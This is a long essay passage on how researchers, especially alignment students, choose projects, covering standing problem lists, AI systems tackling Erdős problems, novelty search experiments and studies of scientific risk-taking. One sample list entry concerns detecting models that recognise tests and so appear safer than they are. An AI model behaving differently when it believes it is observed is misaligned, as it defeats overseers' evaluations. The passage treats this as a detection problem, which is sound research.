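Fantl notes that human researchers choose a far wider range of projects than agents do, so they have less need to choose at random. They may lose some of that variety if they ask the same few models what to work on. A student who does so has reason to be wary of the model's top suggestion, because it is the one other students are most likely to have received too.

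## Keeping a standing list of problems to try new techniques on

A student who waits for promising techniques can keep a standing list of important unsolved problems and check whether each new technique could help solve any of them. The student chooses the problems on the list based on their goals, and uses the latest technique to decide which one to work on now.

### Hamming's 10 to 20 problems and Feynman's dozen

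Hamming said that most great scientists have 10 to 20 important problems that they want to find a way to attack. When a new idea seems to bear on one of them, he said, they drop everything else and pursue it. He admitted that this often fails, but thought a scientist needs only a few successes.

Hamming's example of a missed chance came from a friend at Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory. Hamming had remarked that it was lucky the fission experiment took place in Europe when it did, because it got the United States working on the atomic bomb. The friend replied that physicists at Berkeley already had data that would have revealed fission, but had not analysed it because they were busy building more equipment. Hamming said he couldn't vouch for the story. Even if it is true, it is a better argument for looking at one's data than for keeping a list. A list would have helped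 only if a question on it had given someone a reason to analyse the data sooner.

People usually credit the physicist Richard Feynman with the best-known version of this advice, but it comes second-hand from the mathematician Gian-Carlo Rota, in *Ten Lessons I Wish I Had Been Taught*. In Rota's account, Feynman told people to keep a dozen favourite problems in mind, though mostly dormant, and to test every new trick or result against each of them. Once in a while there would be a hit, and others would take them for a genius. Rota doesn't say when or where he heard this. He published it in 1997, nine years after Feynman's death, and he opens the article by admitting to "an occasional embellishment of reality" in his earlier reminiscences. The advice may still be good, but Rota's account is weak evidence of how Feynman worked.

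Another of Rota's lessons suggests why a list might help. He noticed that even the best mathematicians, including David Hilbert, keep reusing a few tricks. If so, the person who invents a trick may never try it on a problem from another field, and someone who has kept that problem in mind can be the first to apply it there.

### Writing an entry

A title such as "test awareness" is not enough to check a technique against. An entry should also record why the problem matters, what blocks it, what kind of technique would remove the block, and the quickest test. The student who worries about models that detect tests could write this one:

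| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Problem | Find out whether a model has detected a test when it doesn't mention this in its written reasoning. |
| Why it matters | A model that detects a test can look safer than it is, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. |
| What blocks it | A detector built from one kind of test may fail on another, and in ordinary use nobody knows the right answer to check it against. |
| What would unblock it | A measurement of the model's internal activity that still works on unfamiliar kinds of test. |
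| Quickest test | Write 50 pairs of prompts for a small open model that differ only in one clue that the model is in a test. Confirm that the model can pick out the test when asked. Then count how often the technique picks it out, using a kind of clue that played no part in building the detector. |

Suppose the student has just read about the Assistant axis, the direction in a model's internal activity that Christina Lu's team linked to the chatbot's usual character. The axis passes part of the check, because researchers can measure it without reading the model's output. But it measures which character the model is playing, and a model could play the Assistant equally well in a test and in real use. The match therefore also assumes that detecting a test moves a model closer to the Assistant end.

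That is only a guess, but the student can test it in an afternoon by counting in how many of the 50 pairs the test version of the prompt is closer to the Assistant end than the ordinary version. If the axis has nothing to do with tests, the count should be about 25. A count of 32 or more would happen by luck about 3% of the time, and 40 or more less than 0.01% of the time. The student could decide beforehand that 40 would justify a week's work, while 32 would justify only testing another 50 pairs. Test prompts may sound more formal than ordinary ones, so the student should include some pairs that differ only in formality.

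The student's own sparse autoencoder is a worse match for this entry, because earlier ones made poor detectors for unfamiliar data. Unless the new version fixes that weakness, the student can decide within five minutes not to try it on this problem. The student can write the reason and the date under the entry to avoid repeating the check next month.

### How much time the list takes

Most checks will end like the second one. Checking 12 problems against 20 new techniques a year means 240 checks, or 20 hours at five minutes each. If 1% look promising, the student gets two or three leads a year.

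The 1% is invented, and the value of the list depends on it. At that rate, the student has about a 9% chance of getting no leads in a given year. If one lead in five passes its quick test, the student will find something worth a longer project about every two years. At 0.2%, the leads themselves would come only about once every two years, and a shorter list would make more sense.

### Private lists and published ones

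A private list can include half-formed problems and suit one person's skills, and other people are less likely to be trying the same techniques on the same problems. Published lists, such as *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), save newcomers much of the work of finding out what is unsolved, but everyone can read them, which raises the risk of being scooped.

Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, scattered thousands of questions across papers and letters. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician now at the University of Manchester, started collecting them for his own use in early 2023, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*. He put them on a website so that he could reach them from anywhere. He wondered whether modern techniques that Erdős didn't know could solve the more obscure problems and leave a core of difficult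 ones.

Publishing the list brought help. In autumn 2025, Wouter van Doorn, who works in customer service support, posted progress on a problem about whole numbers with no repeated prime factors. Later that day Terence Tao, one of the best-known living mathematicians, commented that he thought he had found a flaw, but van Doorn persuaded him that the argument was right.

It also brought competition, because AI companies realised they could use the list as a benchmark. Noga Alon of Princeton, who estimates he has solved a few dozen Erdős problems, has stopped trying because he sees no point now that AI can solve them. A student could copy a few published problems into a private list, then add blocks and tests based on what they know that others may not.

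### New AI models and old mathematical problems

AI companies and researchers have tried this on a large scale in mathematics, testing new AI models on standing lists of problems. Perez recommends trying things quickly just after a more capable model appears, which is easier with a list already prepared.

In May 2026, OpenAI announced that a model had disproved a conjecture Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The company was testing a new general-purpose model on a collection of Erdős problems, according to a statement quoted in eWeek's *OpenAI's Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*, and had not aimed it at that conjecture in particular. The model used tools from algebraic number theory, a distant branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the problem.

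Four mathematicians, including Bloom, then used related techniques on another old Erdős conjecture, that a set of numbers cannot have both few different sums and few different products. They disproved a version for real numbers, but the version for whole numbers is still open. This closely fits Hamming's description, because Bloom had already spent years collecting Erdős's problems when the new technique appeared.

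Successes like these don't reveal how often the practice works. In a 2026 lecture quoted by Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, Tao complained that people announce successes and not failures. Running a model on a fixed list solves this problem if the researchers report every attempt. Several teams have now published enough to calculate a hit rate:

- In December 2025, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, ran a Google DeepMind agent on 700 Erdős problems that Bloom's site listed as open. It found five apparently new solutions, three of them to only part of a problem.
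- Another Google DeepMind team reported in May 2026 that its agent had resolved 9 of 353 Erdős statements.
- Adamczewski (2026), in *OEIS Open*, tested models on 492 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of number sequences.
- Adamczewski and Bloom tested five models on 68 Erdős problems that Bloom had chosen as the most difficult and interesting still open.
- OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems and published results on 372 of them in October 2026. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that 63% of the 372 were full solutions. OpenAI soon withdrew three proofs and repaired 14 others.

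| List | Model or agent | Hits | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 Erdős problems | Google DeepMind's agent, December 2025 | 5 | 0.7% |
| 353 Erdős statements | Google DeepMind's agent, May 2026 | 9 | 2.5% |
| 492 sequence conjectures | Claude Opus 4.8, up to $50 each | 147 | 30% |
| 68 difficult Erdős problems | GPT-6 Astra, up to $300 each | 2 | 3% |
| About 4,000 problems | OpenAI's unreleased model | 372, about 234 of them full solutions | 9%, or 6% for full solutions |

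The choice of problems strongly affects how many get solved. Claude Fable 5 resolved 44 of 100 randomly chosen sequence conjectures with a budget of $200 each, but none of Bloom's 68 problems with $300 each. Most of the sequence conjectures had probably received little attention, while mathematicians had studied most of Bloom's problems for decades. A list of neglected problems will therefore produce more solutions, but they may be worth less. Feng and colleagues reported five new solutions, and their experts thought none was substantial enough for a research paper by itself.

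Retrying an old technique is often less useful than waiting for a new one. The main test in *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) cost about $20,000. Further attempts with GPT-6 Astra, often with larger budgets, raised the number of solved problems from two to five, and all the attempts together cost over $220,000. The model also made 172 attempts on 56 of the remaining problems without solving any. But by 29 October 2026, the benchmark's web page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved, many by OpenAI's unreleased model.

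OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that each of its results took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, which Leech and colleagues convert very roughly to $100–$1,000. That average leaves out the problems on which the model made no progress, so the two efforts are hard to compare on cost. Still, a student who has failed at a problem several times with one technique has good reason to put it back on the list until a new technique appears.

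Mathematicians can also check solutions by computer. Adamczewski and Bloom required every solution to be written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of a proof. Alignment researchers have no such check, so they have to design a test for each problem on their list and judge what a good result would mean.

### Stale, vague and forced matches

Entries on the mathematical lists can also be out of date. Feng and colleagues' agent correctly answered 13 problems listed as open on Bloom's site, but eight already had solutions in the literature. "Open" there roughly means that at least one professional mathematician has searched the internet for a solution and failed to find one. The answer to one of the eight was in an offhand remark in a 1981 paper, apparently made without realizing that it solved an Erdős problem.

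*From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against treating 13 out of 700 as a success rate for proofs, because the 13 include old solutions and nobody had independently confirmed that all 700 problems were open.

Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, had a similar disappointment on Christmas morning 2025. He posted what he believed was the first solution to an Erdős problem produced entirely by a language model, and a few hours later another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the problem in a 1977 paper.

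An alignment entry can also become outdated because the reason for it disappears. For example, an entry on how ARC should divide its computing power would probably be out of date now. The student can date each entry and spend an hour searching for recent work before starting an experiment.

Vague entries waste time even when the answer is right. Of the 200 agent answers that Feng and colleagues could grade, 63 were technically correct, but 50 of those answered a question that Erdős had not meant to ask, often a trivial one. Sometimes the site or Erdős himself had left out a condition. More often, a term had several definitions and the agent used a different one from the site.

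The answer to one problem in Google DeepMind's later run depended on the meaning of "density". The agent disproved the claim under one reading and proved it under another, and a third reading is still open. By Adamczewski and Bloom's count, the agent's nine results unambiguously resolved only four problems. When a problem on their own list was vague, Bloom chose the one question that best captured its spirit, usually the hardest one.

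"Make models honest" would be a bad alignment entry for the same reason. Almost any technique could seem relevant to it, so the five-minute check wouldn't help the student choose.

Forced matches are harder to notice, because the researcher wants the technique to fit. If the student, out of enthusiasm, calls another 5% of the 240 pairings promising, that adds 12 leads a year. Spending a day on each would take nearly five times as long as all the checking.

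The Assistant axis could easily become a forced match, since it fitted the entry only with an added assumption. Suppose the count comes out at 27, and the student rewrites the problem as finding out which character a model plays during tests. The technique would then fit perfectly, but the student would have lost the reason for working on the problem. The student would do better to leave the original entry unchanged, write the new question separately, and decide a week later whether it is important enough for the list.

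## Whether important discoveries can be aimed at

A standing list of problems only helps if a researcher can tell when a new technique brings one of them closer to a solution. The AI researchers Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley argue that people usually can't tell this for the most ambitious problems, because the steps that lead to a great discovery rarely resemble it. Anyone who judges each step by how close it seems to the goal will therefore tend to reject the right ones.

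One of Lehman and Stanley's examples is the computer. kingcnut's *Review Essay* points out that ENIAC, the first general-purpose programmable computer, contained over 18,000 vacuum tubes. Engineers had first used such tubes to detect radio signals, and somebody who set out in 1900 to build a computer would have seen no reason to work on radios. They generalise from such cases in their 2015 book, which FoAM's *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* quotes at length: "Almost no prerequisite to any major invention was invented with that invention in mind." Lehman and Stanley make an exception for modest goals, which are only a step or so away.

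### Rewarding robots for doing something new

Their best evidence comes from software. In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) used an evolutionary algorithm to find a neural network that could steer a simulated robot through a maze. The algorithm tests a population of 250 networks, scores them, and breeds the next generation from the best ones, with random changes.

The usual score is how close the robot gets to the exit. But a robot in a dead end can be close to the exit with a wall in between. To get out, it first has to move away from the exit, which lowers its score. The algorithm therefore keeps breeding robots that stay in the dead end. Lehman and Stanley call such a score deceptive. They compare it to a finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when people pull their fingers apart and loosens when they push them together.

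Their alternative, novelty search, scores a network by how different its behaviour is from what other networks have done:

1. Run each network in the maze for a fixed time and record where the robot stops.
2. Compare that point with the stopping points of the current population and of an archive of earlier robots that were unusual when they appeared.
3. Score the network by its average distance to the nearest of those points.
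4. Add the network to the archive if its score is above a threshold.
5. Breed the next generation from the highest-scoring networks, and stop when a robot reaches the exit.

If x is the new behaviour and μ<sub>1</sub> to μ<sub>k</sub> are the k most similar behaviours so far, the novelty of x is

ρ(x) = (1/k) × [dist(x, μ<sub>1</sub>) + … + dist(x, μ<sub>k</sub>)].

In the maze, "dist" is the squared distance between two stopping points. Suppose k is 3. A robot that stops in a crowded corner, with its three nearest neighbours 1, 2 and 2 units away, scores (1 + 4 + 4) / 3 = 3. A robot whose three nearest neighbours are 10, 12 and 14 units away scores about 147, even if it is further from the exit. Once other robots start stopping there too, the score for that area falls, and the search moves elsewhere.

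Lehman and Stanley compared novelty search with the usual score and with random scores. The table gives the number of runs that produced a robot able to reach the exit:

| Maze | Runs per method | Novelty | Closeness to the exit | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 | 40 | 40 | 21 |
| Hard | 40 | 39 | 3 | 4 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 100 | 5 | 2 | not tested |

Rewarding robots for getting close to the exit worked no better on the hard maze than scoring them at random. On the medium maze it always worked eventually, but took 56,334 trials on average, compared with 18,274 for novelty search.

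The next experiment used a two-legged robot that had to walk as far as it could in 15 seconds. Robots bred for novelty walked 4.04 metres on average and 13.7 at best, compared with 2.88 and 6.8 for those bred for distance. A robot that kicks its legs as it falls may be closer to walking than one that topples a long way forward, but a distance score favours the one that topples.

The comparison depends on how the experimenters measured progress. A reader of *[Book Review] Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* objects that A*, a standard route-finding method, searches for a goal efficiently when it has a good estimate of the remaining distance. An experimenter with a map of the maze could likewise score each robot by the distance left along the corridors, so that entering a dead end would no longer raise its score. The misleading measure of progress was a handicap in this maze, but having a goal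 did not have to be. Lehman and Stanley would answer that nobody has a map for an ambitious research problem.

They also warn against concluding that novelty search is "better". It doesn't tend to improve a solution after finding one, so they suggest using it to find a rough solution and then refining that with an ordinary score.

### Breeding pictures

The idea for novelty search came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images. A small neural network generated each image. A user saw 15 images, picked the most appealing, and got a new set of variations on them. Users could publish a result, and others could continue from it. In *The Picbreeder Experiment*, Stanley counted almost 10,000 images and over 1,000 users.

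Stanley was breeding variations on an alien face when he noticed that its eyes had moved down and now looked like the wheels of a car. According to *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), this led him to novelty search. In a 2015 interview with the University of Central Florida, where he taught, he said that almost all of the site's interesting discoveries came from people who weren't looking for them.

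Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, tested whether a computer could find the same images on purpose. They took six images from the site and ran the same algorithm with a score for resemblance to each one. They made 20 attempts per image, with up to 30,000 generations in each:

| Image | Generations on Picbreeder | Successful attempts out of 20 |
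|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1 | 14 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 |
| Skull | 74 | 0 |

The original Skull on Picbreeder took 74 generations of 15 images, or about 1,100 in total, while each failed attempt to find it again went through about 4.5 million. The Skull's ancestors looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish, all of which would score low on resemblance to a skull.

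The comparison is less fair than it looks, because Woolley and Stanley chose the Skull after somebody had found it. Suppose there are 1,000 appealing images and a session has a 1 in 1,000 chance of reaching each one. A user who would be happy with any of them succeeds about 63% of the time, while a user who wants one particular image nearly always fails. The first user does better by accepting more outcomes, not by searching better. Woolley and Stanley partly concede this when they suggest that Picbreeder's real result is its steady supply of interesting images. That is a good result for a website, but an alignment researcher who needs a way to detect deception can't accept an unrelated discovery instead. The maze experiment doesn't have this problem, since every method had to reach the same exit.

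In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) deliberately reproduced the Skull with gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks, which adjusts all the connections a little at a time to reduce the error. The 2011 attempt therefore failed partly because of its search method.

But the trained network was messier inside than the one from Picbreeder. Kumar and colleagues compare it to a program full of copied and pasted code, where several pieces do the same job and unrelated functions interfere with each other. By adjusting connections, the researchers could vary one underlying feature of an image much better in the Picbreeder networks than in the trained ones. If research works the same way, a team that heads straight for a result may get it in a form that is hard to build on. Schulman had a similar worry about making a robot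 walk with hand-written rules. However, the evidence comes from networks that each draw a single picture, and Kumar and colleagues don't claim that all goal-driven training has this effect.

Removing the goal does not produce good discoveries by itself, either. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt Picbreeder with AI models in place of the users. The models had no target and could follow their own preferences, but they kept returning to the same images and published dozens of minor variations on them. The human users' collection was better on most measures.

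Giving the models 1,000 different personalities made the collection much more varied, and by one measure slightly more varied than the human one, but 10–20% of it was then noisy patterns that nobody could interpret. The main experiments used an old model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the newer Gemini 3 Pro did worse. People on Picbreeder seem to have supplied both variety and good judgment about what was worth keeping.

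### From robots to researchers

The mathematician Reuben Hersh welcomed the book in *Novelty Wins, "Straight Toward Objective" Loses!* (2015) as support for scientists who want to work on whatever interests them. The maze and walking experiments support this less than he suggests, because researchers are in a very different position from the robots.

Novelty search needs a great many quick trials. It solved the hard maze after 35,109 trials on average, which would take a researcher running one experiment every working day about 140 years. Perez's trials take one day, which is short for research, and even he uses his own and his colleagues' judgement to avoid running most of the trials he could.

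Novelty search also needs a good measure of difference. Lehman and Stanley measured novelty by where each robot stopped, which suits the task of reaching an exit. When they treated any two robots at the same distance from the exit as equally novel, the search succeeded in only 11 of 40 runs. Nobody has a comparable measure for research projects. The student could change one setting in the sparse autoencoder every day and get a new result each time without learning anything.

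In their book, Lehman and Stanley recommend following what is interesting, using novelty as a rough guide. This is more sensible advice for a person, but it replaces a formula with research taste, and the maze experiments provide no evidence about how reliable that taste is.

The maze without its outer walls may be the closest match to research. Robots could get high novelty scores by wandering outside in slightly different directions, without learning anything about the maze, and novelty search succeeded in only 5% of runs. Rewarding closeness to the exit succeeded in 2%, so having a goal didn't solve the problem. Lehman and Stanley also tried both methods on hundreds of random mazes. Both failed more often as the mazes became more complicated, though novelty search held up better.

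A researcher can work out why an attempt is failing, which a scoring rule can't do. For example, someone caught in a finger trap who thinks about how it tightens will push inward without trying every other movement first. Working backward from a goal can also lead to steps that don't resemble it. Schulman wanted a robot to tie knots and found that he needed trajectory optimisation.

Lehman and Stanley reply that open-mindedness doesn't help someone whose compass points the wrong way. This is a good objection to judging every step by its resemblance to the goal, but a researcher can also ask what the goal requires. In 1900, someone who wanted to build a computer might have worked out that it needed a fast electrical switch. It would have been much harder to guess that the switch would come from radio, but they could still have kept it on a list of missing parts and recognised the vacuum tube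 when it appeared.

The moon landings are an obvious counterexample to the book's argument, since they were both ambitious and planned. The answer, in kingcnut's account, is that by the 1960s engineers could divide much of the problem into steps they knew how to approach, which they could not do in 1865, when Jules Verne imagined firing people into space from a giant cannon. This is reasonable, but it could make the argument impossible to refute, because people could call any planned success modest after the fact. To avoid that, a researcher has to judge how ambitious the goal is beforehand, for example by listing its requirements and checking whether each has an experiment to start on. If several have none, the goal is probably ambitious in Lehman and Stanley's sense.

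Their historical examples also involve many goals. Engineers used vacuum tubes to receive radio signals, and the magnetron powered radar before it heated food in microwave ovens. The people who made these devices had practical purposes, though these differed from the later ones. So the examples are better evidence for having many different goals in a field than for having none.

The same is true of Picbreeder. Its users could form goals during a session, as *The Emergence of Canalization and Evolvability in an Open-Ended, Interactive Evolutionary System* (2017) notes, but many people with different motives contributed to the longer lines of descent. Lehman and Stanley accept that individuals can have objectives as long as the whole system has no single one. A student can therefore agree with much of their argument and still work toward a goal, preferably one that few others share.

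### Newton, Darwin and Galileo

Richard Ngo made a similar claim about AI research in December 2025, in the exchange where he and Shah disagreed about partial measures. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had advised researchers to choose work by asking how it would help advanced AI go well. Ngo thought this kind of reasoning steers people away from important science. He said, in what he called a provocative version of the claim, that it is nearly impossible to predict how the most important breakthroughs will be useful. He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin, before they had invented their theories, trying to predict how mechanics or evolution would change the world and considering only plans that would work within ten years.

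Newton wanted to explain how bodies move, and Darwin wanted to explain where species come from. Each could tell whether an idea helped answer his question without knowing how the answer would be used. An alignment researcher who wants to know how goals form inside a neural network can judge ideas the same way. If the question is specific enough, this could even count as goal-driven research by Schulman's definition. Ngo is probably right that Newton could not have predicted the uses of mechanics, but that argument is strongest against requiring researchers to identify a practical use before they start.

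*In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) argues for curiosity with a story about glass. David Bau, who leads an interpretability lab, was responding to the same Google DeepMind post at a NeurIPS workshop. In 1600, the glassmakers of Murano, near Venice, were producing spectacles, which Bau compares to practical interpretability work such as detecting when a model is lying. In 1608, a Dutch spectacle-maker applied for a patent on a spyglass. Galileo heard about the invention in June 1609, built his own within days, and soon increased its magnification from threefold to twentyfold. He showed the Venetian Senate ships hours before they were visible to the naked eye, and the senators, who saw the telescope's military potential, doubled his salary.

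Then he pointed the telescope at the sky. Bau says Galileo had no practical reason to do this and was just curious. He saw craters on the moon and moons around Jupiter, and his observations changed how people understood the universe. Bau thinks AI offers a similar opportunity, because researchers now have a second example of intelligence and can inspect every calculation inside it. He wants some of them to ask what thinking, belief and meaning are, even if the answers have no practical use.

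A reader, Davi, objected that the story made Galileo's curiosity seem idle, when Galileo had spent years on the deepest scientific questions of his time and hoped the telescope would help answer them. Bau agreed and edited the essay, which now explains that Copernicus had proposed about sixty years earlier that the Earth goes round the Sun, and that Galileo found the idea compelling. Bau added that he didn't mean to recommend spending all our days on "idle random musings".

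The correction makes Galileo a poor example of research without a goal. He had an important open question and a new instrument that gave him a way to attack it, which is very close to what Hamming recommended. Another reader similarly said that the prospect of a definite answer made Galileo curious. The story is still a good argument against judging work only by its practical use, since a Venetian official who cared only about ships would have had no reason to look at Jupiter.

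### Too much curiosity, or the wrong kind

Google DeepMind's team accepts that undirected exploration may produce the largest breakthroughs, and its members disagree about how much of it the field should do. But the team thinks too many researchers already choose such work for its appeal, so it concludes that the next researcher should probably choose something more practical.

This is compatible with most of what Ngo and Bau say about history. Suppose one curiosity-driven project in 100 is worth 1,000 and the others are worth nothing, while every practical project is worth 5. Curiosity-driven projects are then worth 10 on average, twice as much as practical ones. A researcher who did 20 of them would have an 82% chance of producing nothing of value, but a field that did 500 would produce about five breakthroughs on average.

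However, people may have already taken the best questions. If only one in 400 of the next projects would succeed, their average value falls to 2.5, and a new researcher should choose practical work even though curiosity-driven work has done more good in the past. The team doesn't say how many people do each kind of work or how much one more person would add, so Ngo can reasonably reject its judgement that there is too much curiosity-driven science.

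One commenter told Ngo that curiosity had also driven AI progress, and so had helped create the present danger. They would hesitate to encourage even safety researchers to follow their curiosity, because someone who doesn't think carefully about strategy could make things worse. As an example, they said their own early interest in cryptocurrency might have done more harm than good.

Ngo answered that AI researchers in the field's first few decades really were trying to understand thought. He thought that with deep learning, researchers put that effort on hold in favour of improving scores that were easier to measure. He admitted that it is easy to fit such a story to the past. To check it, he suggested asking whether the criticism that deep learning explained little about thought was a significant reason why more researchers didn't work on it. He suspected that it was, but had not looked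 it up.

Even if the history supports him, the commenter's worry remains, because other people can use a discovery for purposes its discoverer never considered. The Venetian senators wanted the telescope for spotting ships, whatever Galileo hoped to see with it. A student who wants to know how goals form inside a network can't foresee every use of the answer, but can ask before starting whether AI companies would use it mainly to make their models safer or more capable.

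## What studies of scientists' choices have found

Stories about Galileo or Newton can't settle how scientists should choose projects, because someone can usually find another story that supports the opposite conclusion. A direct test would follow thousands of projects from the start, including the failures, and record whether each began with a goal or an idea. None of the large studies does this. Researchers have worked mainly from grants, papers and patents, which rarely show why anybody started a project. They have learned more about related questions, such as whether practical research is more useful and whether scientists take enough risks.

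### Understanding and use

Donald Stokes, a political scientist, argued in his 1997 book *Pasteur's Quadrant* that people are wrong to place research on a single line from basic to applied. He asked two separate questions: does the researcher want to understand something fundamental, and does the researcher have a use in mind? The answers give four kinds of research, and he named three of them after scientists:

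| | No use in mind | Use in mind |
|---|---|---|
| Seeks fundamental understanding | Niels Bohr, on the structure of the atom | Louis Pasteur, on microbes |
| Does not seek it | no name | Thomas Edison, on electric lighting |

Pasteur wanted to understand what microbes do, and also to stop drinks from spoiling and people from falling ill. A study that compares useful research with other research puts him in the same group as Edison, so it can't show whether seeking understanding helps.

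Neither of Stokes's questions separates goal-driven from idea-driven research. Bohr had no use in mind, but he wanted to explain why atoms are stable, which is specific enough to count as a goal in Schulman's sense. An engineer who reads about a new battery and tries a slightly different coating has a use in mind but starts from an idea.

### Grants aimed at diseases

*The Applied Value of Public Investments in Biomedical Research* (Li, Azoulay and Sampat, 2017) is the largest study of whether it helps to aim research at a practical use. It examined 365,380 grants that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) awarded between 1980 and 2007, and looked for private companies' patents that cited papers from each grant. About 31% of the grants had a paper cited in a company's patent, while 8% led directly to a patent.

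Half of the grants were classed as disease-oriented because software matched their summaries to at least one disease in a standard medical vocabulary. Patents cited research from 35% of the disease-oriented grants and 30% of the others. Patents on approved drugs eventually cited research from about the same share of each group, although the share rose more slowly for the grants without a disease in their summary.

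About a quarter of the grants came from NIH requests for proposals on a particular disease or problem. These grants are the closest in the data to goal-driven research, though the funder chose the goal. Patents cited them about as often as they cited grants for projects that scientists had proposed on their own, and drug patents cited them slightly more often.

Li and colleagues found that medical research without an obvious use gets used nearly as often as research on a named disease. This doesn't show that goals make no difference, because they counted any patent, whatever it was for. If a cancer grant produced a paper that contributed to a patent on an AIDS treatment, the grant counted as a success. A goal-driven researcher would want to know how often cancer grants helped with cancer. The comparison also covers only proposals approved by NIH reviewers, who may have turned down the basic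 research that looked least likely to help anyone.

### Safe and risky choices in chemistry

Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans (2013), in *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies*, studied risk instead of use. They took about 6.5 million summaries of biomedical papers and built a network in which each point is a chemical. A line joins two chemicals once a paper has mentioned both. They then sorted the lines in each new paper into five types, depending on how they changed the network:

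- A jump brings in a chemical that is new to the network.
- A new consolidation joins two known chemicals for the first time, within a cluster that papers often mention together.
- A new bridge joins two known chemicals from different clusters for the first time.
- A repeat consolidation or a repeat bridge goes over a connection that somebody has already published.

Between 1983 and 2008, repeats made up 85.8% of the connections in published papers, new connections between known chemicals 12.4%, and jumps 1.8%. These proportions hardly changed over the period, although the number of untried connections grew from 22 to 188 times the number of known ones. Foster and colleagues conclude that scientists were not taking full advantage of their opportunities.

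The growth in opportunities is weaker evidence for this than it looks. A thousand chemicals can form about 500,000 pairs and ten thousand can form about 50 million, whether or not any of the extra pairs are worth studying. Foster and colleagues accept that most of the pairs may be worthless, but they cannot count the good ones.

Their figures on rewards are more useful to someone choosing a project. They counted citations in the three years after publication and classified each paper by the most novel thing in it. The last column below shows the success rate at which a riskier project would receive as many citations on average as a repeat project, assuming for illustration that 90% of repeat projects lead to a paper.

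| Project | Average citations if published | Success rate needed |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat only | 8.38 | 90% |
| At least one new connection | 11.00 | 69% |
| At least one new chemical | 12.90 | 58% |

Foster and colleagues think that risky projects are unlikely to succeed this often, so a scientist who only wanted citations should choose safer ones. They may be right, but this is a judgement, because failed projects leave no paper to count. If only 40% of projects with a new chemical succeeded, such projects would average about 5.2 citations per attempt, compared with 7.5 for repeats.

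Scientists take more risks than that reasoning would recommend, perhaps because they hope for a major success. Foster and colleagues studied papers that winners of 137 scientific prizes published in the 30 years before their award. The winners introduced new chemicals more often than other scientists, and winners of the top prizes also made more new connections within clusters. This evidence has the same weakness as Hamming's advice to study successes, because plenty of scientists may have taken the same risks and won nothing. Foster and colleagues ask whether the winners were more far-sighted or just luckier.

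These findings don't show whether a researcher should start from a goal. A chemist who spends ten years trying to make one malaria drug work could publish only repeats, while a colleague who tests whatever plant extract looks interesting could publish a series of jumps.

### Which choices would speed up a whole field

The best choice for one scientist may not be the best for everyone else. In *Choosing experiments to accelerate collective discovery* (2015), Rzhetsky, Foster and colleagues used a similar network to study which strategies would uncover its connections fastest. They judged a strategy by how many experiments it needed to find a given share of the connections known today, as the science writer Philip Ball explains in *Chemistry World*.

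UChicago Medicine's *Scientific research is conservative but could be accelerated, analysis finds* (2015) describes a study in which researchers used a supercomputer to test thousands of strategies. The efficient strategies grew riskier over time and involved more distant connections. Scientists did the opposite, concentrating increasingly on well-known molecules. Publishing failed experiments would also help, since other people could avoid repeating them.

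The measure favours speed over importance. A connection that leads to a drug counts the same as one that nobody uses, and a strategy gets no credit for finding something that real scientists haven't yet found. Two outside researchers raised other doubts in Inside Science's *Is Science Getting Less Risky?* (2015). Daniele Fanelli of Stanford said that scientists may have good scientific reasons for choosing cautious experiments, and that a study of published papers can't rule this out. John Ioannidis, also at Stanford, said that combining existing results and advancing step by step are sometimes worth more than disruptive innovation.

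The simulations give some support to Kitcher's argument that a field benefits when its members spread out. But they don't show whether each member should start from a goal or an idea, since researchers could spread out by pursuing different goals or by trying different techniques.

### Long funding and the freedom to change course

In 1980, the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked NIH to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two of them and advised him to drop the third, an attempt to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells, because they thought it had almost no chance of working. NIH gave him the grant anyway, and he put nearly all his effort into the third project. Four years later, the reviewers wrote that they were glad he had ignored their advice, and in 2007 he shared a Nobel Prize for the work.

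*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) begins with this story and then tests whether more forgiving funding leads to more work like Capecchi's. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private research organisation, appoints scientists for five years and typically renews them at least once. It funds the person, who can drop a failing approach without asking permission. The first review is fairly lenient, and a scientist who loses the appointment gets two more years of money. A standard NIH grant lasts three to five years and pays for a specific project with results promised in advance.

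HHMI picks outstanding scientists, so for a fair comparison Azoulay and colleagues chose NIH-funded scientists in the same subfields who had won prestigious early-career prizes, and gave more weight to those most like the HHMI group. They estimate that an HHMI appointment increased the number of papers a scientist published by 39%, and the number that ranked among the most-cited 1% by 96%. HHMI scientists also moved to new topics more often, and a wider range of journals cited them.

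They also had 35% more flops, meaning papers with fewer citations than anything they had published before the appointment. Azoulay and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the scientists took more risks. But their total output rose by 39%, so the share of papers that flopped barely changed, while the share that became major hits rose by about 40%. The change in topics is better evidence of risk-taking than the increase in flops.

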